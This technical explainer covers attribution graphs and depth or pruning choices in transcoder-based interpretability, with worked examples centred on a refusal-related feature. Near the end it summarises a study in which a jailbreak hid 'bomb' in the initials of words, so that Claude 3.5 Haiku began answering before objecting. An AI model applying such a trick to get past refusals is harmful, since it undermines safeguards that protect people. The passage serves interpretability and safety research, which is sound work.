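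A backward pass from the centre feature runs towards the start of the network, so the tool needs another method to find the feature's outputs. One method is a forward derivative. The tool takes what the centre feature writes to the residual stream, carries it forward through the frozen attention heads while holding the outputs of all other features fixed, and takes the inner product of the result with each later feature's input vector. The other method is to run a backward pass from every possible target and pick out the centre feature's contribution to each. On a prompt of 20 tokens with 100 active features per token, this could take almost 2,000 passes. If the tool has already computed the full attribution graph, it has run these passes and only needs to look up the edges that start at the centre feature.

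For virtual weights, the two directions take about the same amount of computation, since each connection is one inner product. The inputs all add to the centre feature's input, but the outputs still have no natural total because each adds to the input of a different feature, and those features can have very different scales.

The scale of a feature is partly arbitrary. Suppose we double a feature's input vector and threshold and halve its output vector. Its activation and every attribution into it double, but its output to the stream stays the same, so the model's behaviour doesn't change.

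A feature's largest outgoing edge can therefore be a tiny part of the receiving feature's total input. Suppose the harmful-request feature contributes 3.0 to a feature that marks the assistant's turn to speak, and 0.9 to the apology feature. If their total inputs are 150 and 1.2, the harmful-request feature supplies 2 per cent of the assistant-turn feature's input and 75 per cent of the apology feature's. Sorting by edge size would still put the assistant-turn feature first. Without the harmful-request feature's contribution, the assistant-turn feature's input would fall only to 147, while the apology feature's would fall to 0.3, which might be too low for it to fire.

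Dividing each contribution by the receiving feature's total makes outgoing edges easier to compare, but the total can be misleading if large positive and negative inputs cancel. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", one earlier feature, for the opening bracket, supplied 104.1 per cent of the activation at a "1", 102.6 per cent at the "2" and 314.2 per cent at the "3". By the "3", one bracket has closed, and a feature for closing brackets reduces the activation to less than a third of the opening bracket's contribution.

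One remedy is to ignore the signs when computing the total. The contributions to the harmful-request feature were 1.6, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 2.8 without their signs. The pathogen feature's share is then 57 per cent, compared with 89 per cent of the actual input. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, but they no longer show whether a connection raises or lowers the feature's input.

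### Rules for what to keep

The simplest rule keeps a fixed number of connections per feature, such as the ten strongest. This makes the size of the view predictable, but it brings in eight irrelevant inputs when a feature has only two important ones, and it drops most of the inputs when a feature adds up hundreds of weak ones.

A strength cut-off adapts to these differences, for example by keeping every connection that supplies at least 15 per cent of a feature's input. But the researcher can't know in advance how large the view will be, and a cut-off based on the raw contribution instead of the share would have the problem of scale.

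Both rules select connections by their effect on the next feature, but that effect may make little difference to the centre. Suppose the scientific-writing feature has an activation of 1.0, with 0.8 of its input from the pathogen feature and 0.2 from a feature for journal abstracts. The abstracts feature passes the cut-off because it supplies 20 per cent of the input. But the scientific-writing feature's weight on the harmful-request feature is −0.5, so the abstracts feature lowers the centre's input by only 0.1 through this route.

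*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a search that scores whole paths instead. If a feature for the word "anthrax" contributes 1.5 to the pathogen feature, and the pathogen feature's weight on the centre feature is 0.8, the path's score is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is the amount of the centre feature's input that arrives by that path.

The search starts with a path that contains only the centre feature. In each round, it extends every current path by one earlier element, which can be a transcoder feature, an attention head or a token embedding. It selects the N best extensions of each path, then keeps only the N best of all those new paths. After L rounds, it returns the paths kept from each round. With N = 5 and L = 3, this gives at most 15 paths, whereas keeping five inputs of every feature would give 155.

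L sets the depth explicitly, but its steps are shorter than those used so far. An attention head counts as an element of the path, so a route from one feature through a head to another feature takes two steps. In an attribution graph, the same route is part of a single edge.

The search is greedy, so it never returns to a path it has dropped. Suppose a feature receives 3.0 from one source and −2.9 from another, and passes the remaining 0.1 to the centre with a weight of 1. The search will probably drop this feature in the first round. It then never finds the two strong sources behind it, even though a change in either could have a large effect on the centre.

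To merge the paths into a graph, Dunefsky and colleagues add up the scores of all the distinct paths that begin at a feature. The pathogen feature's direct path scores 1.6 and its path through scientific writing scores 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4, so its merged score is 1.2. They count shared parts of paths only once. If two longer paths both pass through the pathogen feature on their way to the centre, its direct link still counts as 1.6, not 3.2.

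The search needs a prompt, but Dunefsky and colleagues also describe a prompt-free way to find which tokens directly activate a feature. They take the inner product of the feature's input vector with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko". The feature seems to fire on European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

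Ge and colleagues apply a cut-off during the backward pass. Their method, hierarchical attribution, starts at the target and works backward through the earlier features. For each feature, it computes the contribution to the target through all the routes that are still open. If that contribution is below the cut-off, the method removes the feature and closes every route that passes through it.

Earlier methods often completed the backward pass before removing weak features, which can leave a feature in the graph with no route to the target. With a cut-off of 0.5, they would remove the feature that passes on 0.1 in the example above but keep its source, which has a contribution of 3.0, whereas hierarchical attribution removes both.

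Ge and colleagues compared the two approaches on 20 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", where GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "Mary". Across 30 cut-offs, hierarchical attribution recovered more of the model's output score for a given number of features. The comparison covered one task on one small model, with an output token as the target.

A more serious limitation is that the published algorithm keeps only contributions above a positive cut-off, so it drops everything that lowers the target's activation. It would remove the scientific-writing feature, for example. The cut-off also affects how the researchers check how much of the target's activation a graph accounts for. They remove all error nodes, prune the rest and add up the contributions of the remaining starting points, such as token embeddings.

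In the worked example, this check could give a misleadingly good result. If everything that feeds the pathogen feature survives the pruning, the graph accounts for 1.6 from that feature and 0.3 from the embedding. The total of 1.9 is close to the true 1.8 only because the two missing terms, −0.5 and an error of 0.4, nearly cancel.

### Pruning by cumulative influence

Ameisen and colleagues select nodes from the whole graph at once, keeping those that together account for a chosen share of the influence on the output. A node's influence is the summed strength of all its paths to the output. The next section explains how to compute it for a large graph.

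Suppose the harmful-request feature is part of a graph for the output token "can't". The algorithm first takes the absolute value of each contribution and converts it to a share of the receiving node's input. The token "can't" gets 60 per cent of its input from the apology feature and 40 per cent from a feature for polite conversation. The apology feature gets 75 per cent from the harmful-request feature and the rest from embeddings. The harmful-request feature gets 57 per cent from pathogen names, 18 per cent from scientific writing, 11 per cent from the embedding and 14 per cent from the error node.

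The algorithm then multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the results. The harmful-request feature has one path to the output, with a strength of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. The pathogen feature has two paths, both through the harmful-request feature. The direct link to that feature gives 0.45 × 0.57 = 0.26. The path through scientific writing gives 0.45 × 0.18 × 0.80 = 0.06, since the pathogen feature supplies 80 per cent of the scientific-writing feature's input. The pathogen feature's total influence is 0.32. The second path works against the refusal, but it still adds to the influence because the algorithm has removed the signs.

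Next, the algorithm sorts the nodes from most to least influential and keeps those at the top as long as their combined share of the total influence stays within the threshold. The table ranks only the five features, to keep the example small.

| Feature | Influence on "can't" | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Apology wording | 0.60 | 32% |
| Harmful request | 0.45 | 57% |
| Polite conversation | 0.40 | 78% |
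| Pathogen names | 0.32 | 96% |
| Scientific writing | 0.08 | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the graph keeps the first three features. If the researcher wants to explain several likely next tokens at once, the algorithm weights the influence on each token by that token's probability.

Finally, the algorithm prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying its share of the receiving node's input by that node's influence. An edge that supplies most of the input to a node with little influence therefore gets a low score. By default, the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98 per cent of the total score.

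For the acronym prompt in the first section, the full set of results shows how the threshold affects the size of the graph:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold brings quickly diminishing returns: going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 82 nodes and raises completeness by 0.13, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 99 nodes and raises it by only 0.04. These figures are for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report that the default settings typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. They chose the thresholds by hand to get graphs of a readable size, and describe the choice as arbitrary.

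The size of the graph also depends on how many transcoder features are active before pruning. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by training transcoders with different numbers of active features and pruning their graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, the best graphs came from transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the researchers wanted to keep. Pruning more heavily than that, or not at all, made the graphs worse.

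For long prompts, it is wasteful to compute the full graph and then discard most of it. Ameisen and colleagues can instead build the graph backward from the output. They compute the output node's inputs, estimate which of the nodes found so far have the most influence, and compute the inputs of those next. Nodes whose inputs they haven't computed yet count as errors. The process stops at a chosen number of nodes, so it may follow an important branch for many steps and a weak one for only one step.

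### When the target is a feature

The same algorithm can work back from a feature. It gives the centre feature all the weight that the output tokens had before and sums the paths that end there. Features in later layers have no such path, so the apology and polite conversation features drop out. The pathogen feature's influence is now 0.57 + 0.18 × 0.80 = 0.71, the highest on the list.

In the graph for "can't", the threshold of 0.8 removed the pathogen feature, even though that feature supplied most of the harmful-request feature's input. So a researcher who clicks on a feature in a graph pruned for an output sees only the causes that also matter enough to that output. To build a neighbourhood from the feature's own causes, the researcher has to prune again with the feature as the target, or start from the unpruned graph.

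On the downstream side, a separate cut-off for each node works better. For each later node, the tool can compute the share of its input that traces back to the centre feature, which is 0.75 for the apology feature and 0.45 for the token "can't". The rule could be, for example, to keep every later feature that gets at least a tenth of its input from the centre. Keeping the nodes that make up 80 per cent of the total makes little sense here, because these are shares of different nodes' inputs and their total isn't meaningful.

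Alternatively, the tool could keep only the later features that carry the centre feature's effect to a particular output token. This gives the pruning a clear target again, but it hides the centre feature's other effects, the same problem that arose with the colour-code feature in the first section.

The thresholds also may not suit graphs built around a feature. The node counts and completeness scores in the table come from graphs that explain an output, and a feature in an early layer has far fewer possible causes than an output token. A threshold of 0.8 could leave five nodes around one feature and a hundred around another.

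### What the tools offer

Circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, starts its attribution graphs by default from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set already covers 95 per cent of the probability. It then prunes the graph with the cumulative influence rule. When a user clicks on a node, one pane lists the nodes that most affect it and the nodes it most affects. This is a feature-centred view at depth one, but the graph behind it has been pruned for the output. To see a second step, the user clicks on one of the listed nodes.

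Users can also choose what to explain. The paper mentions functions of the logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens. One example is the difference between two tokens' scores, which would suit a question like why the model wrote "can't" and not "can". The documentation for version 0.5.0 of Hanna and colleagues' library describes the custom targets as "specific logits or directions", which doesn't make clear whether the direction can belong to a feature in a middle layer.

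The same documentation lists a node threshold of 0.8, an edge threshold of 0.98 and a maximum of 7,500 feature nodes, but no setting for depth. With about 100 active features per token, a 75-token prompt would reach that maximum. The supported models range from the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma-3 to the 27-billion-parameter version.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lets people use circuit-tracer without installing anything. Users can create a graph for their own prompt, then group and label its nodes. For Gemma-2-2B, they can also change a feature to see how the output responds. Lindsey and colleagues reported that users had made over 7,000 graphs on the site. The AI research group EleutherAI has released a separate library for such graphs, called Attribute, and the company Goodfire has built its own version for internal use.

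*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes EffectVis, an earlier tool that starts from a feature instead of an output. The researchers built it because looking up related features one at a time was too slow. EffectVis can list the features that a chosen feature affects, the features that make it activate more often, and the features with similar directions. Users place the results on a canvas as cards and can query each card in turn. The paper describes no depth setting, so the user decides how far to explore.

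An effect in EffectVis means that strengthening one feature changes what the model writes, and that the resulting text activates another feature. To measure this, the researchers added a feature's direction to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and let the model write 896 short texts. They then ran these texts through the model and compared the average activations of the layer-12 features with those for ordinary output. All the features belong to the same layer, so they have no direct connections, and the lists in EffectVis don't show the two sides of a neighbourhood, despite the resemblance.

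These measurements have the same problem with scale as outgoing edges. For a feature that fires on months in dates, the largest effect was on a feature that is active on 45 per cent of tokens and has no clear meaning. That feature changed more than three times as much as the next one on the list, which represents the number two, a much more sensible thing to follow a month.

OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, also from 2024, let researchers trace connections between neurons, attention heads and SAE features in small language models, and switch them off to see what changed. Earlier related tools for image classifiers used groups of neurons that respond to the same thing. In one of these tools, a user could pick a group, such as one that detects dog faces, and follow the concepts it triggers in later layers.

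Of the methods described here with published settings, only the path search by Dunefsky and colleagues takes an explicit number of steps. Hierarchical attribution and circuit-tracer select by strength or influence, so a path can be as long as the network allows. A researcher who wants exactly two steps around a feature can save circuit-tracer's unpruned graph, which contains the direct effect of each node on every other. A short script can collect the centre feature's inputs and outputs from this graph and repeat the search from each of them.

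## What the depth setting trades off

A script that repeats the search from each new feature needs a depth limit. Each further step adds causes or effects to the view, but it also multiplies the number of features someone has to read, and the outermost ones account for a shrinking part of what happens at the central feature. A researcher can calculate the gain and the loss for any given graph.

### Depth as a cut in a series

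To find the pathogen feature's influence in the last section, we multiplied the input shares along each path and added the results. A graph with thousands of nodes has too many paths to list, so Ameisen and colleagues do the same calculation with a matrix $S$, which has a row and a column for every node. The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The shares ignore signs, as before, so the entries in a feature's row add up to 1.

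Multiplying $S$ by itself gives $S^2$, whose entries add up the strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes. $S^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The influence of one node on another is the total over all lengths:

$$\text{influence} = S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots = (I - S)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the expression on the right gives the whole sum with a single matrix inversion. The series is finite because features only feed into features in later layers, so a path can pass through each layer at most once. A depth limit ends the series sooner. A limit of two, for example, keeps only $S + S^2$.

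In this example, a centre feature T has three features upstream of it, A, B and C, and there is a single input token, x. T gets 0.5 of its input from B, 0.3 from C and 0.2 directly from x. B gets 0.8 from A and 0.2 from x. C gets 0.5 from A and 0.5 from x, and A gets all of its input from x. Everything starts at x, so x's total influence on T is 1. The table shows which paths carry that influence.

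| Path length | Paths from x to T | Strength | Share of T explained so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → T (0.20) | 0.20 | 20% |
| 2 | x → B → T (0.10), x → C → T (0.15) | 0.25 | 45% |
| 3 | x → A → B → T (0.40), x → A → C → T (0.15) | 0.55 | 100% |

At depth one, the view traces only 20 per cent of T's input back to the token. It shows B and C, which supply the other 80 per cent, but not what feeds into them. Feature A doesn't appear, even though 55 per cent of T's input passes through it, more than passes through B.

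Depth two can also mislead about which route matters most. At that depth, the traced influence from x is 0.15 through C and 0.10 through B, so C looks like the main route. The third step adds 0.40 through B and 0.15 through C, bringing the totals to 0.50 for B and 0.30 for C.

All five boxes are already on the screen at depth two, and the third step adds only the line from x to A. A tool that draws every connection between the boxes it shows would include that line at depth two. So with the same depth setting, one tool could explain 45 per cent of the feature and another could explain 100 per cent.

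The same matrix also shows downstream effects. If A is the centre feature, depth one shows B and C, which get 0.8 and 0.5 of their input from A. T appears only at depth two, although A indirectly accounts for more than half of its input.

### What each further step costs

A view of depth three has up to 155 upstream features if each feature has five inputs, and up to 1,110 if each has ten. If it takes a minute to check a feature's label against the passages that activate it, checking every label could take more than two and a half hours for the smaller view and eighteen and a half hours for the larger one.

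If the tool keeps only a few inputs per feature, the features it keeps account for less of the centre's input at each greater depth, because the fractions kept at each step multiply. Suppose the kept inputs always supply 80 per cent of a feature's input, and no path reaches a token before the third step. The features at depth one then account for 80 per cent of the centre's input, those at depth two for 64 per cent, and those at depth three for about 51 per cent. To account for 80 per cent at depth three, the tool would need to keep about 93 per cent at every step, which could take many more inputs per feature.

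A tool with room for about 155 upstream features can show five inputs per feature for three steps or twelve inputs per feature for two, so a deeper view has to be narrower. The deeper view suits a feature at the end of a long chain, and the broader one suits a feature that adds up a dozen moderate inputs. A researcher usually doesn't know which kind of feature she has until she looks at the strengths of its inputs.

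### Why the same depth differs between tools

A depth of three means different things in different tools, partly because tools count steps differently. For example, the path search by Dunefsky and colleagues counts attention heads as separate steps, while an attribution graph doesn't. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs that represent the residual stream as a series of connections, two per layer. In a 32-layer model, getting from the last layer back to a token's embedding takes 64 steps in those graphs and one in an attribution graph.

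Chain length also depends on the type of feature, because per-layer dictionaries can learn the same feature again at every layer, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the average length of the paths from the prompt's tokens to the output. The average was 2.3 steps for a CLT with 10 million features and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. They give these figures with the graphs for one prompt about capital cities, so they may describe only that prompt. But they also compared path lengths across a set of ordinary text prompts, and they count shorter paths among the most important advantages of CLTs.

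Depth two can miss much of the influence even when the average path length is 2.3. In the worked example, the average length of the paths into T, weighted by strength, is 0.20 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.35, and depth two explains only 45 per cent. If two-step paths carried 70 per cent of the influence and three-step paths the rest, the average would be 2.3, and depth two would explain 70 per cent. These averages also cover the whole distance from token to output, whereas a centre feature in the middle of the network has only part of that distance on each side.

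Longer chains also lose more to reconstruction errors. Any path that reaches an error node ends there, so some of a feature's input can't be traced back to the prompt even at unlimited depth. For a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the share of influence that traces back to tokens was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores, which are calculated node by node, were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

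The two measures may differ so much because small losses multiply over longer paths. If each step keeps 0.80 of the input, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about 0.60 (0.80 to the power of 2.3). For the per-layer transcoders, a path of 3.7 steps that each keep 0.78 keeps about 0.40. These results are close to 0.61 and 0.37, but the calculation is rough and uses path lengths from a different prompt, so the match may be partly luck.

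### One Copenhagen feature or seven

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is an analogy whose answer is Denmark. With per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph replaces that chain with features in layer 1. A researcher who started at the end of the per-layer chain with a depth of three would find only more Copenhagen features along that path, while in the CLT graph her first step would take her back to layer 1.

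The simplest interpretation is that the seven features do the same job. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow exponentially in length from layer to layer, and the model rescales the stream before each block reads it. Anything an early layer wrote therefore shrinks after rescaling unless later layers write it again. If the Copenhagen features only keep the city's name strong enough for later layers to read, one feature that writes to many layers is a fair summary of them.

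The shorter graph is also easier to trace. If the dictionary lacks one feature in a chain, the trace stops there and misses everything further upstream. If the dictionary had a 95 per cent chance of containing each of the seven features, it would contain the complete chain only about 70 per cent of the time.

But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other over the following layers, which repetition alone wouldn't explain. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the CLT graph misrepresents the model's causal structure, a risk Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

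The way they train CLTs gives some reason to take this risk seriously. Training adds a penalty for every active feature, to keep the number of active features low:

$$\text{penalty} = \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a\big)$$

Here $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant, and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by joining the feature's output vectors for all layers. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1.

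Suppose $c \times a = 1$ and a feature writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer. Its penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76. If the feature writes such a vector to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, and the penalty rises only to tanh(2) = 0.96. Four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of 4 × 0.76 = 3.05. The penalty therefore favours one early feature with many outputs over a series of later features, whether the later layers only repeat the information or compute something new from it.

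*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a toy network that computes a true-or-false function. The researchers knew the network's real circuit, so they could compare it with the CLT's version. They found that a CLT can represent a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step connections and still match the network's behaviour.

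Suppose a network computes B from A and then C from B. A CLT could learn to compute C directly from A, so its graph would have lines from A to B and from A to C, but none from B to C. Raising the depth wouldn't show a researcher who starts from C that the network computes C from B, because that connection isn't in the graph.

The same work reports preliminary evidence from language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggest very different mechanisms for the same behaviour. Nobody knows the real circuit in those cases, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that the CLT is the one that is wrong.

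A researcher can at least measure how far her centre feature reaches. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) defines a ratio for the share of a CLT feature's output, measured by vector length, that goes to layers after the one where the feature reads. The paper applies this ratio to openly available CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) and Gemma 2 2B (26 layers). In their own CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, some write strongly through to the last layer, and most fall in between. If the centre feature or its main sources have a high ratio, one step may represent computation across many layers, and a per-layer graph of the same prompt is a useful comparison.

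### Fixed depth or fixed influence threshold

A tool can keep every node whose influence on the centre exceeds a threshold, instead of limiting the number of steps. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.4 keeps A (0.55) and B (0.50) and drops C (0.30), whereas a depth of one keeps B and C and drops A. The threshold gives the better answer here if the researcher wants to know what T mostly depends on.

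A fixed depth makes clear exactly what a view excludes. If a feature is missing from a depth-two view that keeps all connections, no path of one or two steps links it to the central feature. Most tools also limit the number of neighbours, which weakens this guarantee. But a depth-two view omits even strong three-step paths, and a fixed depth doesn't adjust to the prompt. Kervadec and colleagues found that models use more of their connections when they are less certain of the next token and when the word is rare. A depth that suits a common phrase may therefore be too shallow for an unusual one.

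A threshold can remove much of a feature's input when that input comes from many weak sources. Suppose 50 features, all about details of the same topic, each supply 1 per cent of T's input. A threshold of 5 per cent removes all of them, and so half of T's input. Grouping the features first would solve this, but somebody has to notice that they belong together.

A threshold can also keep a feature on the screen while hiding the features that connect it to T. Suppose A feeds ten intermediate features, each of which takes all its input from A and supplies 6 per cent of the input to T. A's influence on T is 0.6, so it passes a threshold of 0.1, but each intermediate feature has an influence of only 0.06 and is hidden. The view then shows that A is important but shows no route from A to T.

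The size of the graph is also hard to predict. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes graphs traced back from chosen targets in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, with a cut-off and a cap of 1,000 nodes instead of a depth limit. The researchers then merged positions and pruned the graphs with the same 80 and 98 per cent thresholds as circuit-tracer. With identical settings, the final graphs for 51 targets in the image part of the model ranged from 8,436 to 65,259 edges. The median graph had 310 nodes, which is a lot to read for one target.

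An influence threshold and a maximum depth work better together. A tool can expand only the features whose influence on the central feature is above the threshold, and stop at the maximum depth even if some features still qualify. It should then report how much of the central feature's input it has not traced, so the user can see what the limits removed.

### How large a subgraph has to be

Neither rule has a natural setting. Several groups have looked for one by keeping part of a model's graph, switching off the rest and measuring how well the model still performs. These experiments start from the model's output and mostly use larger units than features, so their numbers don't transfer directly to a neighbourhood, but they do show how quickly the gains shrink as more of the graph is kept.

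Kervadec and colleagues studied ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of about 5,000 short passages, they started at the last token in the last layer and repeatedly added the strongest available connection until the subgraph reached a chosen size. They used 26 sizes, ran the model with each subgraph, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the full model.

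About 0.1 per cent of the connections was enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1 per cent, the subgraph recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the total probability. Recovering more took roughly ten times as many connections. By their count, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has just over five million connections on a passage of 100 tokens, so 0.1 per cent of them is about 5,000.

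The smallest subgraphs drew mostly on early layers, and the connections added as the subgraphs grew came mostly from later layers. A limit that counts layers back from the output would therefore exclude the connections that contributed most to the prediction. This is less of a problem in attribution graphs, where an early feature can be a single step from the output.

*GKnow* (2026), a study of how models handle gender, searches models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for the smallest circuits that reach 80 per cent of the original performance. It increases the circuit size by 10,000 edges at a time. A circuit of 10,000 edges is less than 1 per cent of such a model's graph, and one of 100,000 is less than 7 per cent.

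They also found that the circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes reproduced the model's behaviour on a pronoun task better than the circuit built for that task. So a subgraph can be large enough to reproduce a behaviour without being specific to it.

The choice of target can even decide the result of a comparison. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one given adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. The task was to name the right person in sentences like the one about Mary and John in the last section. The researchers ranked the connections in each model and counted how many it took to reproduce a given share of the behaviour.

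The ordinary model needed fewer connections at 70 per cent, and both models needed the same number at 80 and 85 per cent. At 90 per cent, the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 connections and the ordinary model needed 4,000. At 95 per cent, the adversarially trained model needed 2,000 and the ordinary model needed 16,000, about half of the 32,491 connections in the graph.

The paper reasonably sets aside the result at 70 per cent because it treats subgraphs below 85 per cent as too poor to count as circuits. But a researcher who had picked a single threshold in advance would have reported no difference between the models at 85 per cent and an eightfold difference at 95 per cent.

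### Choosing a depth and checking the choice

The right depth depends first on what the researcher wants to know. One step may be enough to see what directly triggers a feature, or to tell apart two similar features like the two for "green". To find out which words in the prompt are responsible, she has to extend the view to the tokens, however many steps that takes.

She can then calculate how much of the centre feature each depth explains before drawing anything, using only the centre's row of $S$, $S^2$, $S^3$ and so on. The calculation also shows where the untraced input is. In the worked example, depth two leaves 55 per cent of T untraced, and all of it passes through A, so she can trace the rest by expanding A alone instead of adding another step everywhere. If a large untraced part is in error nodes, more depth won't recover it.

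Greater depth also makes predictions about the real model less accurate, because effects pass through more layers. A later section covers this. A third step that adds 3 per cent to the explained share is probably not worth the extra features and uncertainty.

Once she has a finding, she should check whether it holds at other settings. She can write the claim down, then repeat the analysis with one more step, one fewer step and a few other thresholds. The claim that B is T's largest direct input would pass this test, but the claim that T depends on x mainly through C would fail, because it holds at depth two and reverses at depth three.

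This check matters most for findings about the shape of a graph. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions from documents they have looked up, and reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected attribution graphs than answers that aren't faithful to the documents. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses measures of paths and connections to detect faulty reasoning steps. These measures are calculated on graphs pruned to keep a set share of the influence, such as 80 per cent.

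Pruning alone could produce a difference in depth. Suppose two answers depend on the same four-step path, and the path's weakest feature is just above the threshold in one graph and just below it in the other. After pruning, one graph looks deep and the other shallow, although the computations are nearly the same. A difference in depth is more convincing if it also appears at thresholds of 70 and 90 per cent, and with both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders.

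Researchers who report results for a range of circuit sizes don't have to defend a single choice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this when it compares circuits built from neurons, SAE features and other units. The researchers select the nodes using one set of sentences, then measure how well circuits of each size reproduce the model's behaviour on a separate set, because a circuit can fit the peculiarities of the prompts used to find it. A researcher working on one feature can likewise choose the depth using a few prompts and test the claim on others.

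She should also compare the neighbourhood with those of other features, because with enough steps almost everything is upstream of everything else. On a prompt with about 2,000 active features, a view with ten inputs per feature and a depth of three can include more than half of them. Finding the pathogen feature upstream of the harmful-request feature would therefore be weak evidence of a special link. To test for one, she can build neighbourhoods with the same settings around ten other features from the same layer and token position. If the pathogen feature turns up in eight of them, she learns very little about refusals from finding it around the harmful-request feature.

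## Candidate mechanisms studied from a single feature

The harmful-request feature in the worked examples resembles real features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) started from one of these in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and followed its strongest connections upstream and downstream. Other researchers have done much the same with features for arithmetic and for animals in photographs. In some cases the connections showed something that the feature's top examples had not.

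### What feeds a harmful-request feature

Lindsey and colleagues ranked the connections by TWERA, so the search did not depend on any one prompt. Upstream of the general feature, they found features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in hacked software, and downstream they found features for refusals. They do not report a fixed number of steps.

The general feature typically fires in chats where a user asks for something harmful. The upstream features mostly fire on ordinary documents that mention a danger, with no user or assistant involved. Much of the general feature's input comes from upstream features that also fire outside conversations, which a researcher wouldn't learn from reading only the general feature's examples.

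To explain this, the researchers propose that the model learns separate features for many kinds of harm during pretraining on general text, and that finetuning it into an assistant then connects these to general harmful-request features, which trigger a refusal. As evidence, they report that transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is weak evidence, since a transcoder trained on few refusals would probably lack features for them even if the model had them.

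To check the connections on real requests, the researchers made attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts from Sorry Bench, a public test set. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these also had strong TWERA connections to one another. This agreement makes it less likely that the connections only reflect averages over unrelated text, but it can't rule out errors in the transcoder, because the graphs and the TWERA weights both depend on the transcoder.

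A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, gave a more direct test. The user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out "BOMB" and began to answer before it objected. When a user asked the same thing directly, the graph showed features for "bomb" and "make" feeding features for making a bomb. Those fed features for requests about dangerous weapons, which in turn fed the harmful-request features. In the jailbreak, features for bombs were active at the word "BOMB", but the features for making a bomb were not.

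The researchers switched on one of the "make a bomb" features at that word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the answer. This activated the harmful-request features, and the model could refuse immediately. Switching on features for bombs in general did not make a refusal the most likely response at any strength they tried. So the harmful-request features seem to depend on what the user wants to do as well as on the subject. However, the experiment used a single prompt and an unnaturally strong change. The refusal appeared only when the researchers let the attention patterns change, which the graph leaves out.

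### Adding 36 and 59

Labels for arithmetic features are easier to check than a label such as "harmful request". Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because problems with the same answer lie along a diagonal. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced dots.

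The researchers chose features to study from an attribution graph for 36 + 59, which has several parallel paths. In one path, a feature for a number that ends in 9 feeds a feature for adding something that ends in 9. That second feature feeds a lookup feature, which fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup feature feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. In another path, features for the rough sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

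From the "sum ends in 5" feature, it takes three steps upstream to reach the digits of the two numbers. Some intermediate step is unavoidable. Suppose a feature took its input directly from features for the two numbers, $a$ and $b$. With attention patterns fixed, its input would be a sum of two parts, $f(a) + g(b)$, and this equation would always hold:

$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

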